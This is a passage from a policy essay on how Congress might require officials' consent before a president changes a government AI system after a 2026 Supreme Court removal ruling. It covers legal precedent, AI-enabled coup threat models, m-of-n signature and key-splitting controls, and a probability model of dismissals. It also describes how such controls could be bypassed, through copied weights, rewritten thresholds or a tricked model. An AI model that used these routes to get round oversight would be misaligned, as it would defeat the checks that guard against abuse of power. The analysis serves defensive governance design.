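The majority did not directly address inferior officers. These officers work under a more senior official, and Congress may let a department head appoint them. In 1886 and 1988 the Court upheld removal protection for some of them, so an AI safety officer appointed by a cabinet secretary might still be protected. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court had come to describe this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. An officer who can stop a presidential order may not fit that description. The president could also replace the secretary with someone willing to find a cause for dismissal.

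Protection from dismissal is also uncertain for ordinary civil servants, including the engineers who would run an AI system. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that a 2026 regulation had already moved tens of thousands more jobs into a category without the usual safeguards against dismissal.

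Roberts left specialised courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges, out of the ruling. Congress might try to create a similar court to rule on AI orders. Sotomayor doubted that the majority could explain why judges on such courts should be treated differently from agency officials, since the majority considers agencies' decisions executive acts.

Roberts also acknowledged that some offices involve no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with the power to investigate and inform Congress. The ruling thus leaves Congress more room to protect officials who monitor and advise than officials who can block orders. Congress could perhaps protect from removal an inspector who reads an AI system's logs and reports to legislators. If the inspector could also block orders, a court would probably find that the inspector exercised executive power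 and strike down the protection.

The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the justices did not decide what happens to the rest of a statute when a court strikes down its removal protection. In earlier cases the Court usually struck down only the protection and left the agency's powers in place. If Congress gave an AI board wide powers because its members were supposed to be independent, the president would control both the board and its powers after such a ruling. Congress could guard against this by writing into the statute that the powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection.

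### The case for requiring a dismissible official's agreement

Suppose Congress requires the attorney general's consent to lift the limit on searching Americans' messages, but leaves the president free to fire the attorney general. *Slaughter* does not directly forbid this law, because it would not restrict dismissal.

Supporters can start from Congress's power to create offices and decide what they do. A president has no agency, staff or money for an AI system except what Congress provides, so Congress can attach conditions. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable rules on how agencies do their work. The Administrative Procedure Act, for example, requires agencies to publish most proposed regulations and consider public comments before adopting them. A president can fire an agency head for moving too slowly, but the successor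 must follow the same steps.

The majority's reasoning also supports the rule. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning against a president "subject in whole or in part to the control and co-operation of others", and reasoned that officers remain subordinate as long as the president can remove them. On that reasoning, an attorney general who refuses to sign has not taken over the president's power, because the president can appoint someone who will sign and answer to voters for the choice. But the removal power that makes the rule easier to defend in court also lets a president get around it by replacing officials who refuse.

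Quorum and supermajority rules may get around this problem. A quorum is the number of members who must take part before a board can act, and a supermajority is a required share of votes larger than half. The Congressional Research Service lists both among the options Congress apparently still has. The president's party often holds only a bare majority of a board's seats, so a supermajority rule can require the consent of at least one member of the other party.

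If a five-member AI board could have no more than three members from one party and needed four votes to lift the surveillance limit, the president's three allies could not lift it alone. Firing the other two members would make the president's problem worse, because the three who remained could not cast four votes and the limit would stay in place. The president would then have to nominate new members and wait for the Senate to confirm them, because the general law on acting officials does not provide temporary members for independent boards of this kind.

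This works only if the statute bases the voting threshold on all five seats, including vacant ones. Dodd-Frank's approval requirements count only the members then serving, so dismissals make the threshold easier to reach. The FTC has no rule counting vacant seats, so it kept working after Trump's dismissals left only Republicans on the commission. In September 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

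A strict threshold has drawbacks. Two ordinary vacancies would stop the board from approving even a harmless or urgent change. A president could also nominate nominal members of the other party who share the president's views. And if the president could not get the board to act even after firing its members, a court might see the board as a disguised version of the independence that *Slaughter* forbids.

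### The case against

Opponents can reply that the framers knew about consent requirements and chose not to impose one on the president. In the years before 1787, governors in almost every state could act only with the consent of a council. The Constitutional Convention rejected that model, and Roberts made that rejection central to his reading of Article II. On this view, a law requiring the attorney general's signature would restore a small part of the system the Convention rejected.

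The parallel is imperfect because state legislatures generally chose those councils, while a president chooses the attorney general. But one objection raised at the convention applies well to officials the president picks. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina warned that an able council would thwart a president, while a weak one would give the president cover. A loyal attorney general who approved an illegal search would make it look properly reviewed.

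The precedents about procedure also offer only limited support, because they concern rules for agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. Congress would therefore do better to forbid the people who operate the AI system from changing a limit without the required approval than to forbid the president from ordering the change.

The objection is strongest in military command, because the Constitution separately makes the president commander in chief. Even the dissenters in *Slaughter* accepted that courts could intervene if Congress kept a president from carrying out constitutional functions in areas such as war. A law letting a cabinet member veto an attack on an enemy would be an obvious candidate for such intervention.

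Congress has military powers too, including the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for them. Rudesill argued in 2021 that the case for statutory rules on nuclear decisions had grown stronger since the Cold War. He cited a changed security environment, the Supreme Court's wartime rulings after the September 11 attacks, and the long acceptance of FISA and the covert action law. He also wanted the rules in a statute because a president can waive rules that presidents make for themselves. *Slaughter* does not refute this argument, but opponents can now also quote its language about a single responsible president.

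A court would probably let Congress require the attorney general's approval for searches of Americans' messages, but probably not for orders in battle. The cases in between are harder to predict because no court has ruled on a statute that makes a president's own order depend on the consent of a subordinate whom the president can fire.

### Whether the president can sign instead

If the attorney general refuses, the president might try to sign the approval personally. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a president can use a power that a statute gives to a particular officer.

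On one view, all executive power belongs to the president, so the president may make any decision a subordinate may make. Roberts's statement that officers exercise the president's power supports this view. Gorsuch wrote that after the ruling a president can "effectively exercise" the powers of the once-independent agencies.

On the other view, only the officer named in the statute can act, and a president who dislikes the officer's decision must replace the officer. Thomas Jefferson took this position as president, writing that he had no right to interfere with the comptroller of the Treasury, who would no more accept his direction than a Supreme Court justice would. *Myers*, the decision the *Slaughter* majority relied on most, also left room for this view. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote there that Congress might assign some duties so specifically to one officer that a president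 could not overrule the officer in a particular case, but could dismiss the officer afterwards.

*Slaughter* did not settle the point, because Trump had fired a commissioner but had not tried to cast her vote. Gorsuch's word "effectively" fits either view, since a president who can fire everyone at an agency will usually get the decision he wants.

If the president can sign in the attorney general's place, the requirement for the attorney general's concurrence only guarantees consultation. If not, the president has to dismiss an official who refuses and find a willing successor, as Nixon did in 1973. Congress should therefore state that only the named official, and not the president, can give consent. If the wording is vaguer, a court could avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute to allow a substitute. Bush's lawyers did not have to resolve whether the president could sign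 instead in 2004, because no statute required the attorney general's signature.

### Justice Jackson's three categories

Courts would probably approach a dispute over such a statute through Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), known as the steel seizure case. President Truman had ordered the government to take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

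- When Congress has authorised the action, the president has the most power, because the president's own authority and Congress's are combined.
- When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the two may share authority, and the result depends heavily on circumstances.
- When Congress has forbidden the action, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". The president can win only by showing that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

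No statute specifically requires another official's consent before a president loosens the limits on a government AI system. Unless the change breaks some other law, such as FISA, the order falls in the category where Congress has been silent, or even the one where Congress has authorised the president to act, if it has funded the system in broad terms. If a statute required consent, the same order given without it would fall in the category where the president's power is at its lowest ebb, and the government would have to prove that this power was exclusive.

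That is a real gain for Congress, but *Slaughter* limits it. As Sotomayor noted, *Humphrey's Executor* was the only decision Jackson gave as an example of presidential power at its lowest ebb. Roosevelt lost that case in 1935 because Congress had limited his power to dismiss a commissioner, but Trump won in 2026 under the same statute because the majority thought Congress could not limit that power at all. Whether Congress can limit the president's control of a particular AI system therefore depends on whether the justices think the president and Congress share that control.

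### Officials the president cannot dismiss

Congress might try to avoid the problem of dismissal by choosing a concurring official whom the president already cannot fire. The candidates are the vice president, members of Congress and judges.

The vice president is the most tempting choice, and Jonas and McWhorter included the office in their plan for nuclear first use. A loose precedent is the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to manage the national debt. Congress gave seats to the vice president, the chief justice and three cabinet secretaries. Sotomayor cited the commission as an early body that a president could not fully control. Roberts answered that a president could have removed the vice president and the chief justice from the commission, though not from their main offices.

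Sotomayor found no evidence that any president had done so, and noted that the president could not have appointed another vice president to the empty seat. If Roberts is right, a president could end the vice president's role in an AI consent requirement at any time. If the statute named nobody else, no one could then consent, and the limit would stay in place. A court might find that intolerable and strike down the whole requirement. Roberts added that the early commissions don't show that Congress could transfer presidential power to others, least of all to a vice president or a chief justice.

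A statute requiring the consent of a member of Congress, such as the speaker of the House or a committee chair, faces a clearer obstacle and would almost certainly fail under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). That case concerned a law that let one chamber overrule the executive branch's decision to allow an immigrant to stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can take such action only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. It ruled this way even though Congress had adopted nearly 300 such provisions, known as legislative vetoes, over the previous 50 years. A long history of use would not save a consent requirement either, since Roberts cited *Chadha* in *Slaughter* when he refused to defer to the long history of independent agencies.

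In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give budget-cutting powers to the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office. The president alone cannot fire the comptroller general, but Congress could remove this official, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove cannot carry out the law. The comptroller general could therefore probably audit an AI system, but not approve orders to it.

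Congress can still require advance notice of a change and a waiting period, during which it could pass a law to stop the change. It can also forbid the change until it passes a new law, as the Markey–Lieu bill would do for nuclear first use. The 1973 regulation that required the agreement of eight congressional leaders avoided some of these difficulties only because the Justice Department adopted it voluntarily.

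Judges have life tenure, so no president can replace them, and they already approve search warrants and FISA applications. The Constitution confines federal courts to deciding legal cases, so a judge can rule on whether a search meets a legal test but cannot approve a military target on the ground that attacking it seems wise. Judges are best suited to reviewing individual searches, but since 2008 Congress has also had the FISA court review the general procedures of a large surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad. A similar review of the rules an AI system follows when it searches Americans' messages seems possible, and it would give a judge the final decision.

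### War, law enforcement and research

For an AI system used in war, Congress has the least authority to require consent to individual orders. It has more authority over earlier decisions about which autonomous weapons to buy, what tests they must pass, and whether the military may use them inside the United States. Requiring an official to certify that an order is authentic also raises little constitutional difficulty, because it helps the president's real orders take effect. Requiring an official to certify that an attack is lawful is harder to defend, since the president may disagree about the law and has the power of command.

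In law enforcement, Congress writes most of the rules on what agents may collect, and it has required the attorney general's approval for surveillance under FISA since 1978. A similar requirement for AI searches would have a good chance of surviving in court. The main legal risk would come from letting the attorney general veto the choice of whom to investigate, because a president could challenge such a law by citing *Trump v. United States*, which takes a broad view of presidential power over investigations. Congress would be safer regulating the method, for instance by requiring an official's consent before an AI system reads anyone's private messages.

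Congress's position is strongest on research. A federal programme to develop AI models depends on money and legal authority from Congress, and the president has no obvious constitutional power to train a model without them. Congress could fund such a programme on condition that a board approves its largest training runs, with the required share of votes calculated from all the board's seats, including vacant ones.

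One model can serve all three purposes, so engineers could copy a research model onto a military network, and the president could then claim to be giving it orders as commander in chief. A consent requirement for research should therefore cover the transfer, so that an official or a board has to agree before the model becomes a military system.

Congress would also find it easier to set these conditions before it grants the power. Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that a president will usually veto a bill that takes power back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers to recover what it granted by a simple majority. Congress has not yet created a federal developer of frontier models, and a president who wants one may accept a consent requirement to get it.

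## Consent rules for a government AI system: the commands covered and the means of enforcement

Nixon could not fire Cox until someone at the Justice Department signed the dismissal letter, and Trump gave up on promoting Clark in 2021 because too few people would have stayed to work under Clark. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need for other people's cooperation.

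### Why leaders have needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, so power is spread among many people who can withhold some of it. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, explains that American officials might refuse too, because they have their own values and their own duty to obey the law, and they lack many of the president's legal protections. O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, warns that an AI system doing the same jobs would have none of these reasons to refuse. Its developers could train it to obey one person without hesitation.

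In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson further argues that a leader who wants to remove checks on their power currently needs a justification that supporters can rally behind, which limits how openly the leader can grab power. AI systems would need no such justification. The most extreme case is the armed forces. American troops strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, but Davidson thinks current law might allow the military to program robot soldiers simply to follow the commander in chief.

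Automation also weakens threats of mass resignation like the one in 2021. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the president still replaces government staff with AI. The resignations may even help the president, since the people most likely to object have left.

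A formal consent rule matters more in that situation, because it restores by law some of the dependence on other people that was once a practical necessity. But the official named in the rule would also be more isolated. Rosen had the support of his department's division heads, while an attorney general whose department ran mostly on AI would have few colleagues to join a protest.

One objection to this argument is that governments are a long way from running without people. Forethought wrote in 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Models have improved much since then, but the Pentagon's adoption is still uneven. But a coup does not require full automation. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene. Davidson suggests that a leader could succeed with 10% of an automated force if the other 90% did nothing during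 the crisis. A consent rule that makes most military systems wait for approval could therefore still fail if it leaves out a few.

AI systems might also be better than people at refusing illegal orders, since they have no job to lose and developers could train them to follow the law. O'Keefe supports such training but expects clever systems to find loopholes. Forethought adds that a military system might be trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction for when the two conflict. Anyone who can retrain the system can remove its refusals. Law-following AI would therefore make consent less important for illegal orders but more important for orders to retrain the AI.

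Human cooperation is a stronger check on orders that need many people than on orders that need few. A sceptic could argue that it was never dependable, since Bork signed the letter and the administration replaced reluctant prosecutors within a week in 2025, but those orders needed only one or two willing lawyers. Policing a hostile population needs thousands of willing people, and AI threatens this kind of dependence most.

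Finally, a leader strong enough to seize power may be strong enough to abolish the rule. Forethought accepts that many safeguards have this weakness, but replies that some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That is a good reason to have the rule, though it gives little reassurance about a president who has planned ahead.

### Which commands need a second approval

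A large government AI system could receive millions of instructions a day, far too many for senior officials to approve. *Who May Command* (2026), published by GARP, an association of risk managers, treats a change in a system's tools, data access, objective, deployment environment or autonomy as a change of power that needs new authorisation. Work within limits that officials have already approved can continue without it.

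| Command | Frequency and urgency | Could it bear a second approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, such as summarising documents | Constant | No. Keep records and check samples |
| A new use against people at home | Rare, occasionally urgent | Yes, with a short emergency exception |
| Retraining the model or changing its standing instructions | Frequent in research, less frequent in systems already in use | Yes, before the changed system goes into use |
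| Removing safeguards or logging | Rare outside research, seldom urgent | Yes |
| Granting one person or a small group exclusive access | Rare, seldom urgent | Yes, but others should also be able to see how they use it |
| Copying the model's weights to a new location | Rare, apart from automatic copying within a data centre | Yes |

Everyday tasks can still cause trouble if an AI agent passes work to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends generally giving new agents only some of the permissions of the agent that created them. Otherwise, an agent with permission to sort documents could create another that searches private messages without any official's approval.

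O'Keefe's example of a new domestic use is an AI system that combines intelligence, purchased data, security camera footage and mortgage applications to look for possible crimes, then obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch thousands of criminals, but a malicious government could use it only against its opponents. The decision to start such a system is rare and can usually wait for several officials to sign. There would be too many individual searches for cabinet officials to review, so judges or trained staff would have to review them.

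Retraining is harder to regulate because researchers constantly fine-tune models, which means giving them a short extra round of training. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its original rules. Requiring the attorney general's approval for every experiment would halt research, but officials could approve a retrained model before it leaves the laboratory. Forethought also suggests requiring more signatures for projects that use large amounts of computing power. For systems already in use, O'Keefe would let Congress allow maintenance and security fixes in advance while prohibiting changes that adapt the system to riskier purposes.

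Researchers sometimes have good reasons to remove safeguards, for example to find out how dangerous a model could be. Turning off logging is harder to justify and deserves a stricter rule, because it makes every later abuse harder to discover. If a faulty safeguard blocked vital work in an emergency, one official could be allowed to suspend the safeguard for a few hours while the logs kept running.

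Restoring a safeguard should be easier than removing one, so it should usually take only one person's order. The same applies to shutting down a system, unless it is a weapon. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI model's own judgment, but an official who controlled that switch alone could disable the country's defences during an attack or a coup.

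Exclusive access means letting a president or a few officials use a much more capable model than anyone else has. They might ask it for help with political strategy, hacking or weapons design. An attorney general could approve the access and not know how the president then used it. Forethought therefore puts more weight on sharing access. It wants trusted people, including legislators from more than one party, to have the same access as the head of state, or at least to be able to monitor how the model is used.

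Copying the weights may be the most important command to cover. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model elsewhere, without its monitoring or approval rules. Data centres copy weights between their own machines automatically, so a practical rule would cover only copies sent to computers that are not on an approved list.

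Some military orders are too urgent for several officials to consent to each one. A system that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, has seconds to act. Officials could instead approve its limits beforehand, including what it may fire at, where and for how long.

### What the published proposals would require

Forethought describes two ways to stop one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group, so that a general who wanted to use a large force would have to persuade many subordinates. Or the weapons could operate as one large group but act on an order only after several people approved it. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could require more people's approval, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

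Forethought does not say which officials should approve the orders or what happens if the president replaces them, and its later list of policy ideas adds no detail. A judge could still veto orders if the president dismissed those officials, but the judge's veto is the part of the proposal most likely to be too slow for combat.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) instead proposes a board of technical experts for a single national AI project. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or reject key decisions, especially whether to train new models or expand a system's permissions. The experts would probably understand these decisions better than a cabinet secretary would, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss the experts just as easily.

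O'Keefe would have Congress itself list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home, and ban AI from them by default. The ban would exempt development and testing, as well as some low-risk systems, such as those built for one narrow task.

An agency that wanted to use a more general system would build and test a prototype, then send Congress a detailed proposal describing the safeguards, the authorised users and the changes that engineers could make later. Congress could amend the proposal and would approve it by passing an ordinary law. Federal employees who deliberately broke the ban, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

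This proposal has a clear advantage over consent from cabinet officials, because the president cannot dismiss Congress. But Congress would approve a system once, not each order the president gives it, so a president could get approval for a crime-detection system and then misuse it. O'Keefe suggests that approvals could expire after a set period, require regular reports and become void if the agency broke a required safeguard. The criminal penalties are less reassuring, since the president controls federal prosecutors and can pardon offenders.

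O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is unpopular, polarised and short of technical knowledge, and that gridlock might block useful systems for years. He answers that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the size of soldiers' rations. The proposal also includes a new congressional office of AI experts, with separate staffs for the majority and minority parties. Gridlock would leave the ban in place, which would protect people from abuse but deprive them of useful government services.

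A company that supplies AI to the government could add a weaker check. A review body of senior employees would examine contracts and tell the chief executive when one broke the company's standards. The chief executive could overrule the body, but would have to tell employees each year how often this had happened. The review could discourage the company from signing a bad contract, but would do little to prevent a secret order given after the government had installed the model on its own computers.

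Existing policy on nuclear weapons requires human control, which is different from requiring a second person's consent. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes that agreement but notes that it is not binding. A president with sole authority already meets the requirement for human control, so neither the act nor the agreement gives another official a say over the president's decision.

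### Two-person approval at AI companies

AI developers already use a form of the two-person rule to protect model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a process in which an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

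OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights but does not specify how many people must approve. That same month, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the policy behind its controls, so the details of its 2025 system may have changed.

These controls work best against a thief who has taken over one employee's account. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was not trying to protect against "sophisticated insiders", including anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The employees who approve requests also work for the same executives. Forethought wants security that would protect even against those executives, which is closer to what a government would need against a president.

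### How three-of-five approval works

Suppose a law requires at least three of five named officials to approve any change to an AI system's limit on searching Americans' messages. Engineers could enforce this with m-of-n approval, where m is three and n is five.

1. Each official gets a small device that creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key stays in the device and produces digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but cannot forge them.

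2. Engineers store the five public keys in a separate control program, which sits between the people giving commands and the AI system. They set the required number of signatures to three.

3. An engineer who wants to change the limit writes a request that specifies the exact change, the system, the start and end times, and a unique serial number. A computer turns the request into a short digital fingerprint. Altering even one character of the request would produce a different fingerprint.

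4. Each official reads the request separately. Those who agree use their devices to sign the fingerprint, and those who disagree withhold their signatures.

5. The control program checks that three valid signatures from three different keys match the same request. It also checks that the request has not expired and that nobody has used its serial number before.

6. If every check succeeds, the program makes the change and records who approved it. If only two officials have signed, the limit stays in place.

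Ten groups of three could approve the request, and any three officials could block it by refusing. When a command needs approval from m of n people, n − m + 1 of them can block it. Requiring all five signatures would give every official a veto, but one lost device would stop all changes. If only three of the five must sign, a thief who stole two keys could not approve anything, and the officials could still act if two of them lost their keys.

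The control program should be separate from the AI model, because someone might trick or persuade the model into ignoring its training. Forethought suggests training models to refuse sensitive research until several people sign off, which is useful as an extra layer. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point recommends putting the binding check where an adversary cannot argue past it, and anchoring it in hardware that the AI system does not control. If approval does not arrive in time, the system should abandon the action.

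Anyone who can run a copy of the model without the control program can bypass the consent rules, however well the program is written. Engineers can make this harder by encrypting the model's weights and dividing the decryption key among the five officials. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key in 1979, based on the fact that three points determine a parabola.

Suppose the decryption key is the number 7. A computer chooses a random curve that has the value 7 when x is zero, such as y = x² + 2x + 7. It gives each of five officials one of the curve's values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three officials can recover the key by calculating (3 × 10) − (3 × 15) + 22 = 7, and any other three can do a similar calculation. Two officials cannot recover it, because their two points fit many curves. Real systems use very large numbers and a special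 form of arithmetic so that two officials' values reveal nothing about the key.

Dividing the key protects stored weights better than a signature check alone. But once three officials have unlocked the model, its weights are in a computer's memory, where someone with enough access could copy them. The method is therefore good for controlling whether a model can start, but not each order it receives afterwards.

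### Who issues the keys, and what happens after a dismissal

The control program can check a key, but it cannot verify that the person using it is the attorney general. Someone has to decide which key belongs to which office. If that person reports to the White House, the president could order them to register a loyal aide's key as the attorney general's.

One solution is to require three of the five existing officials to approve any new key. This would make it hard for the president to add an impostor, but the officials could shut out a lawful successor whom they disliked. Congress could instead give the job of approving keys to an office outside the White House, though the president might be able to dismiss the head of that office too.

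The choice of what to do with a dismissed official's key largely determines whether the software slows a president down.

| Rule for the key | After the president dismisses an official who refused | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The successor, even an acting one, gets a working key at once | The successor can sign the same day | The software adds almost no protection |
| The dismissed official's key keeps working | The former official can still refuse | A private citizen would hold government power, probably unlawfully |
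| The key stops working, and nobody gets a new one until the Senate confirms a successor | Four keys remain, and three people must still sign | Several vacancies would block even harmless changes |
| The successor's key starts working after a fixed wait | The successor can sign, but not immediately | An ordinary resignation could delay an urgent change |

Suppose two of the five officials are willing to sign and three refuse. If successors get keys at once, the president needs to replace only one of the three with someone more cooperative. If the key stays inactive until the Senate confirms a successor, dismissing all three still leaves the president with only two signatures. Waiting for confirmation is probably the best rule for limits on domestic surveillance, where a long delay is usually acceptable. A fixed wait would be more practical for a system that needs frequent changes.

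The law has to match the software. If a statute lets an acting attorney general give consent, the president can reasonably demand that engineers issue that person a key. If the engineers forget to cancel a dismissed official's key, the program will keep accepting signatures that no longer have legal force.

Cancelling a dismissed official's public key does not erase that official's share of a divided decryption key, so three former officials who had kept their shares could still unlock an old copy of the model. After a dismissal, engineers would need to encrypt the weights with a new key, give new shares to the current officials and destroy the old copies.

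### Whether an administrator can rewrite the rule

The president might not need to replace anyone if one administrator could change the required number of signatures from three to one. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) calls this a "self-authorizing executor", which exists when the people whose control is needed to authorise an action can also carry it out without anyone else. An official who holds one of five keys does not fit this description as long as two other people must still sign, but an administrator who could register a personal key, reduce the threshold to one and run the command would fit it, regardless of the official rule.

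The obvious remedy is to require the same three signatures for any change to the control program, its list of keys or its threshold. Forethought also recommends having several people review the code used to develop a model. It recommends storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, so that investigators could tell if anyone had altered the weights. But a fingerprint reveals tampering only if someone compares the weights with it, and by then the altered model may already have done what it was altered to do.

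Real systems also have exceptions. Anthropic, which required extra reviews for some changes to its security code, still listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished tasks in 2025. A government system would need a way to recover from fires, broken hardware and lost keys, and a president could try to use the recovery procedure to avoid getting the officials' consent. Recovery should therefore restore the last approved version of the system, with all its limits, and not let one technician write a new version.

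No software can fully protect a computer from people who control the building it is in. A president could order technicians to replace the hardware or copy the model before anyone encrypted it. The technicians would then be in the position of the Justice Department lawyers, except that the order might be secret and an AI system might be able to do the technicians' work.

### Whether approvers understand what they are signing

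A digital signature proves that an official approved a particular request, but not that the official understood it. If an engineer described a change as a routine performance update when it also removed the limit on searches, the signature of an official who approved it would still be valid.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, oversight is effective only if reviewers can keep up with the number of decisions and understand them. Large groups of agents make both harder because they take more actions, and the effects depend on how the agents interact. An attorney general who receives 200 technical requests a day will probably start approving them by habit, which is another reason to require consent for only a few kinds of command.

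AI may also write the briefing the official relies on. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about this in nuclear planning. People tend to trust machines too much, especially under pressure, and AI-generated analysis could influence a decision without anyone realising AI had produced it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The same rule would make sense for requests to change an AI system, particularly if the system had helped to write the request.

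Approvers would also need their own technical staff. Before signing, an official could ask those staff to run the old and new versions on the same test cases, including a search that the current limit should block. If the new version carried out that search, the official would know that the change had weakened the limit, however the engineer had described it.

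## A worked example: how replacement weakens a consent requirement

A small model can show how much protection a consent rule still provides when a president can replace an official who refuses, and which features of the rule matter most. All its inputs are invented, so it cannot predict what a real attorney general would do.

Suppose a president wants an AI system to search Americans' messages illegally, but a statute requires the attorney general's consent. Each possible attorney general would agree to the order with probability c. The president dismisses anyone who refuses and asks the successor, and can try n people before the order loses its value. The requirement blocks the order only if all n refuse. If they decide independently, this happens with probability (1 − c)ⁿ.

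### How time turns into tries

Suppose c is 0.3, so that seven in ten possible attorneys general would refuse. If the president can ask only one, the probability that the order is blocked is 0.70. If the president can try three, all three must refuse, and the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. With fifteen, it is under 0.01. Each candidate is still as likely to refuse, but the president needs only one who is willing, and a long list of candidates nearly always includes one.

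The number of tries depends on how long the order stays useful and how soon a successor can sign. Suppose the president has fourteen days. If each replacement takes one day, the president can ask the incumbent and then fourteen successors, which makes fifteen tries. If each takes a week, the president gets three tries. If a new attorney general must wait thirty days before giving consent, the president can ask only the incumbent. With the same candidates, the chance of blocking the order rises from under 1% with one-day replacements to 70% with the thirty-day wait.

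A president could realistically try a few attorneys general in two weeks, though probably not fifteen. In 1973, Nixon found a willing official on his third try, within an afternoon. In both 2025 cases, the administration found one in less than a week.

The model overstates the rule's protection in one respect, because a president doesn't choose successors at random and can ask them about the order before appointing them. If the incumbent would agree with probability 0.3 and a hand-picked successor with probability 0.9, a single dismissal cuts the chance of blocking the order to 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. With randomly chosen successors, it would take six or seven dismissals to lower the chance that far.

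### A second office, and loyalists in both

The statute might also require the defense secretary's concurrence. If the two officials decide independently and the president can ask each only once, both agree with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so the chance of blocking the order rises from 0.70 to 0.91. Replacement lowers this chance too, to 0.57 if the president can ask up to three people in each office.

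The second office adds much less protection if the president chose both officials for the same loyalty. Suppose that whenever the attorney general would agree, the secretary would agree nine times in ten. With one try each, both agree with probability 0.27, so the chance of blocking the order is 0.73. The second signature raises that chance by three percentage points instead of 21, and would not raise it at all if the two officials always gave the same answer.

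A president who plans ahead can also raise c itself, by filling the offices with loyalists before any dispute.

| Chance of blocking the order | 1 try per office | 3 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office, c = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.34 | under 0.01 |
| Two independent offices, c = 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.57 | under 0.01 |
| One office, c = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| Two independent offices, c = 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.002 | almost 0 |

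When c is 0.9, even a rule that allows no replacement at all blocks the order only one time in ten.

Research on presidential appointees gives some support for a figure as high as 0.9. Lewis and Richardson (2019) used surveys of federal executives from the end of the Bush and Obama presidencies to study how closely appointees followed the president's wishes (*When Do Elections Matter*). The most responsive appointees worked in the president's own executive office and in agencies that were presidential priorities. Presidents fill more than 3,000 posts and cannot find enough people who are loyal, competent and acceptable to the Senate, so they save the most loyal for the posts they care about. A post that controlled a powerful AI system would surely be one of these.

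But appointees in the most conservative agencies were less responsive under both presidents. Lewis and Richardson suggest that the professional norms of law enforcement and the military may be one reason, which is mildly encouraging for a rule that relies on the attorney general and the defense secretary. The surveys also measured responsiveness in general, and an appointee who eagerly carries out the president's policies may still refuse a plainly illegal order, as Trump's appointees did in 2021. A value of 0.9 is therefore realistic for someone picked with the order in mind, but probably too high for an ordinary cabinet member.

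### When a dismissal costs too much

So far, dismissing an official has done the president no harm. Suppose instead that each dismissal does 20 units of harm, through bad press, lost votes in Congress or resignations, and that the order is worth 100 units to the president. If another attempt succeeds with probability c, its expected value is 100c, so the president dismisses the official and tries again if 100c is greater than 20.

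With c at 0.3, the expected value is 30 and the president keeps dismissing people until time runs out. If a dismissal costs 40, the president gives up after the first refusal, and the office blocks the order with probability 0.70 however quickly a successor could start. The cost may also rise with each dismissal. If the first costs 20 and the second 40, the president replaces one person and then stops, so the office blocks the order with probability 0.49. With c at 0.9, the president would dismiss people at any cost below 90 per dismissal, so choosing loyalists weakens the political check as well as the legal one.

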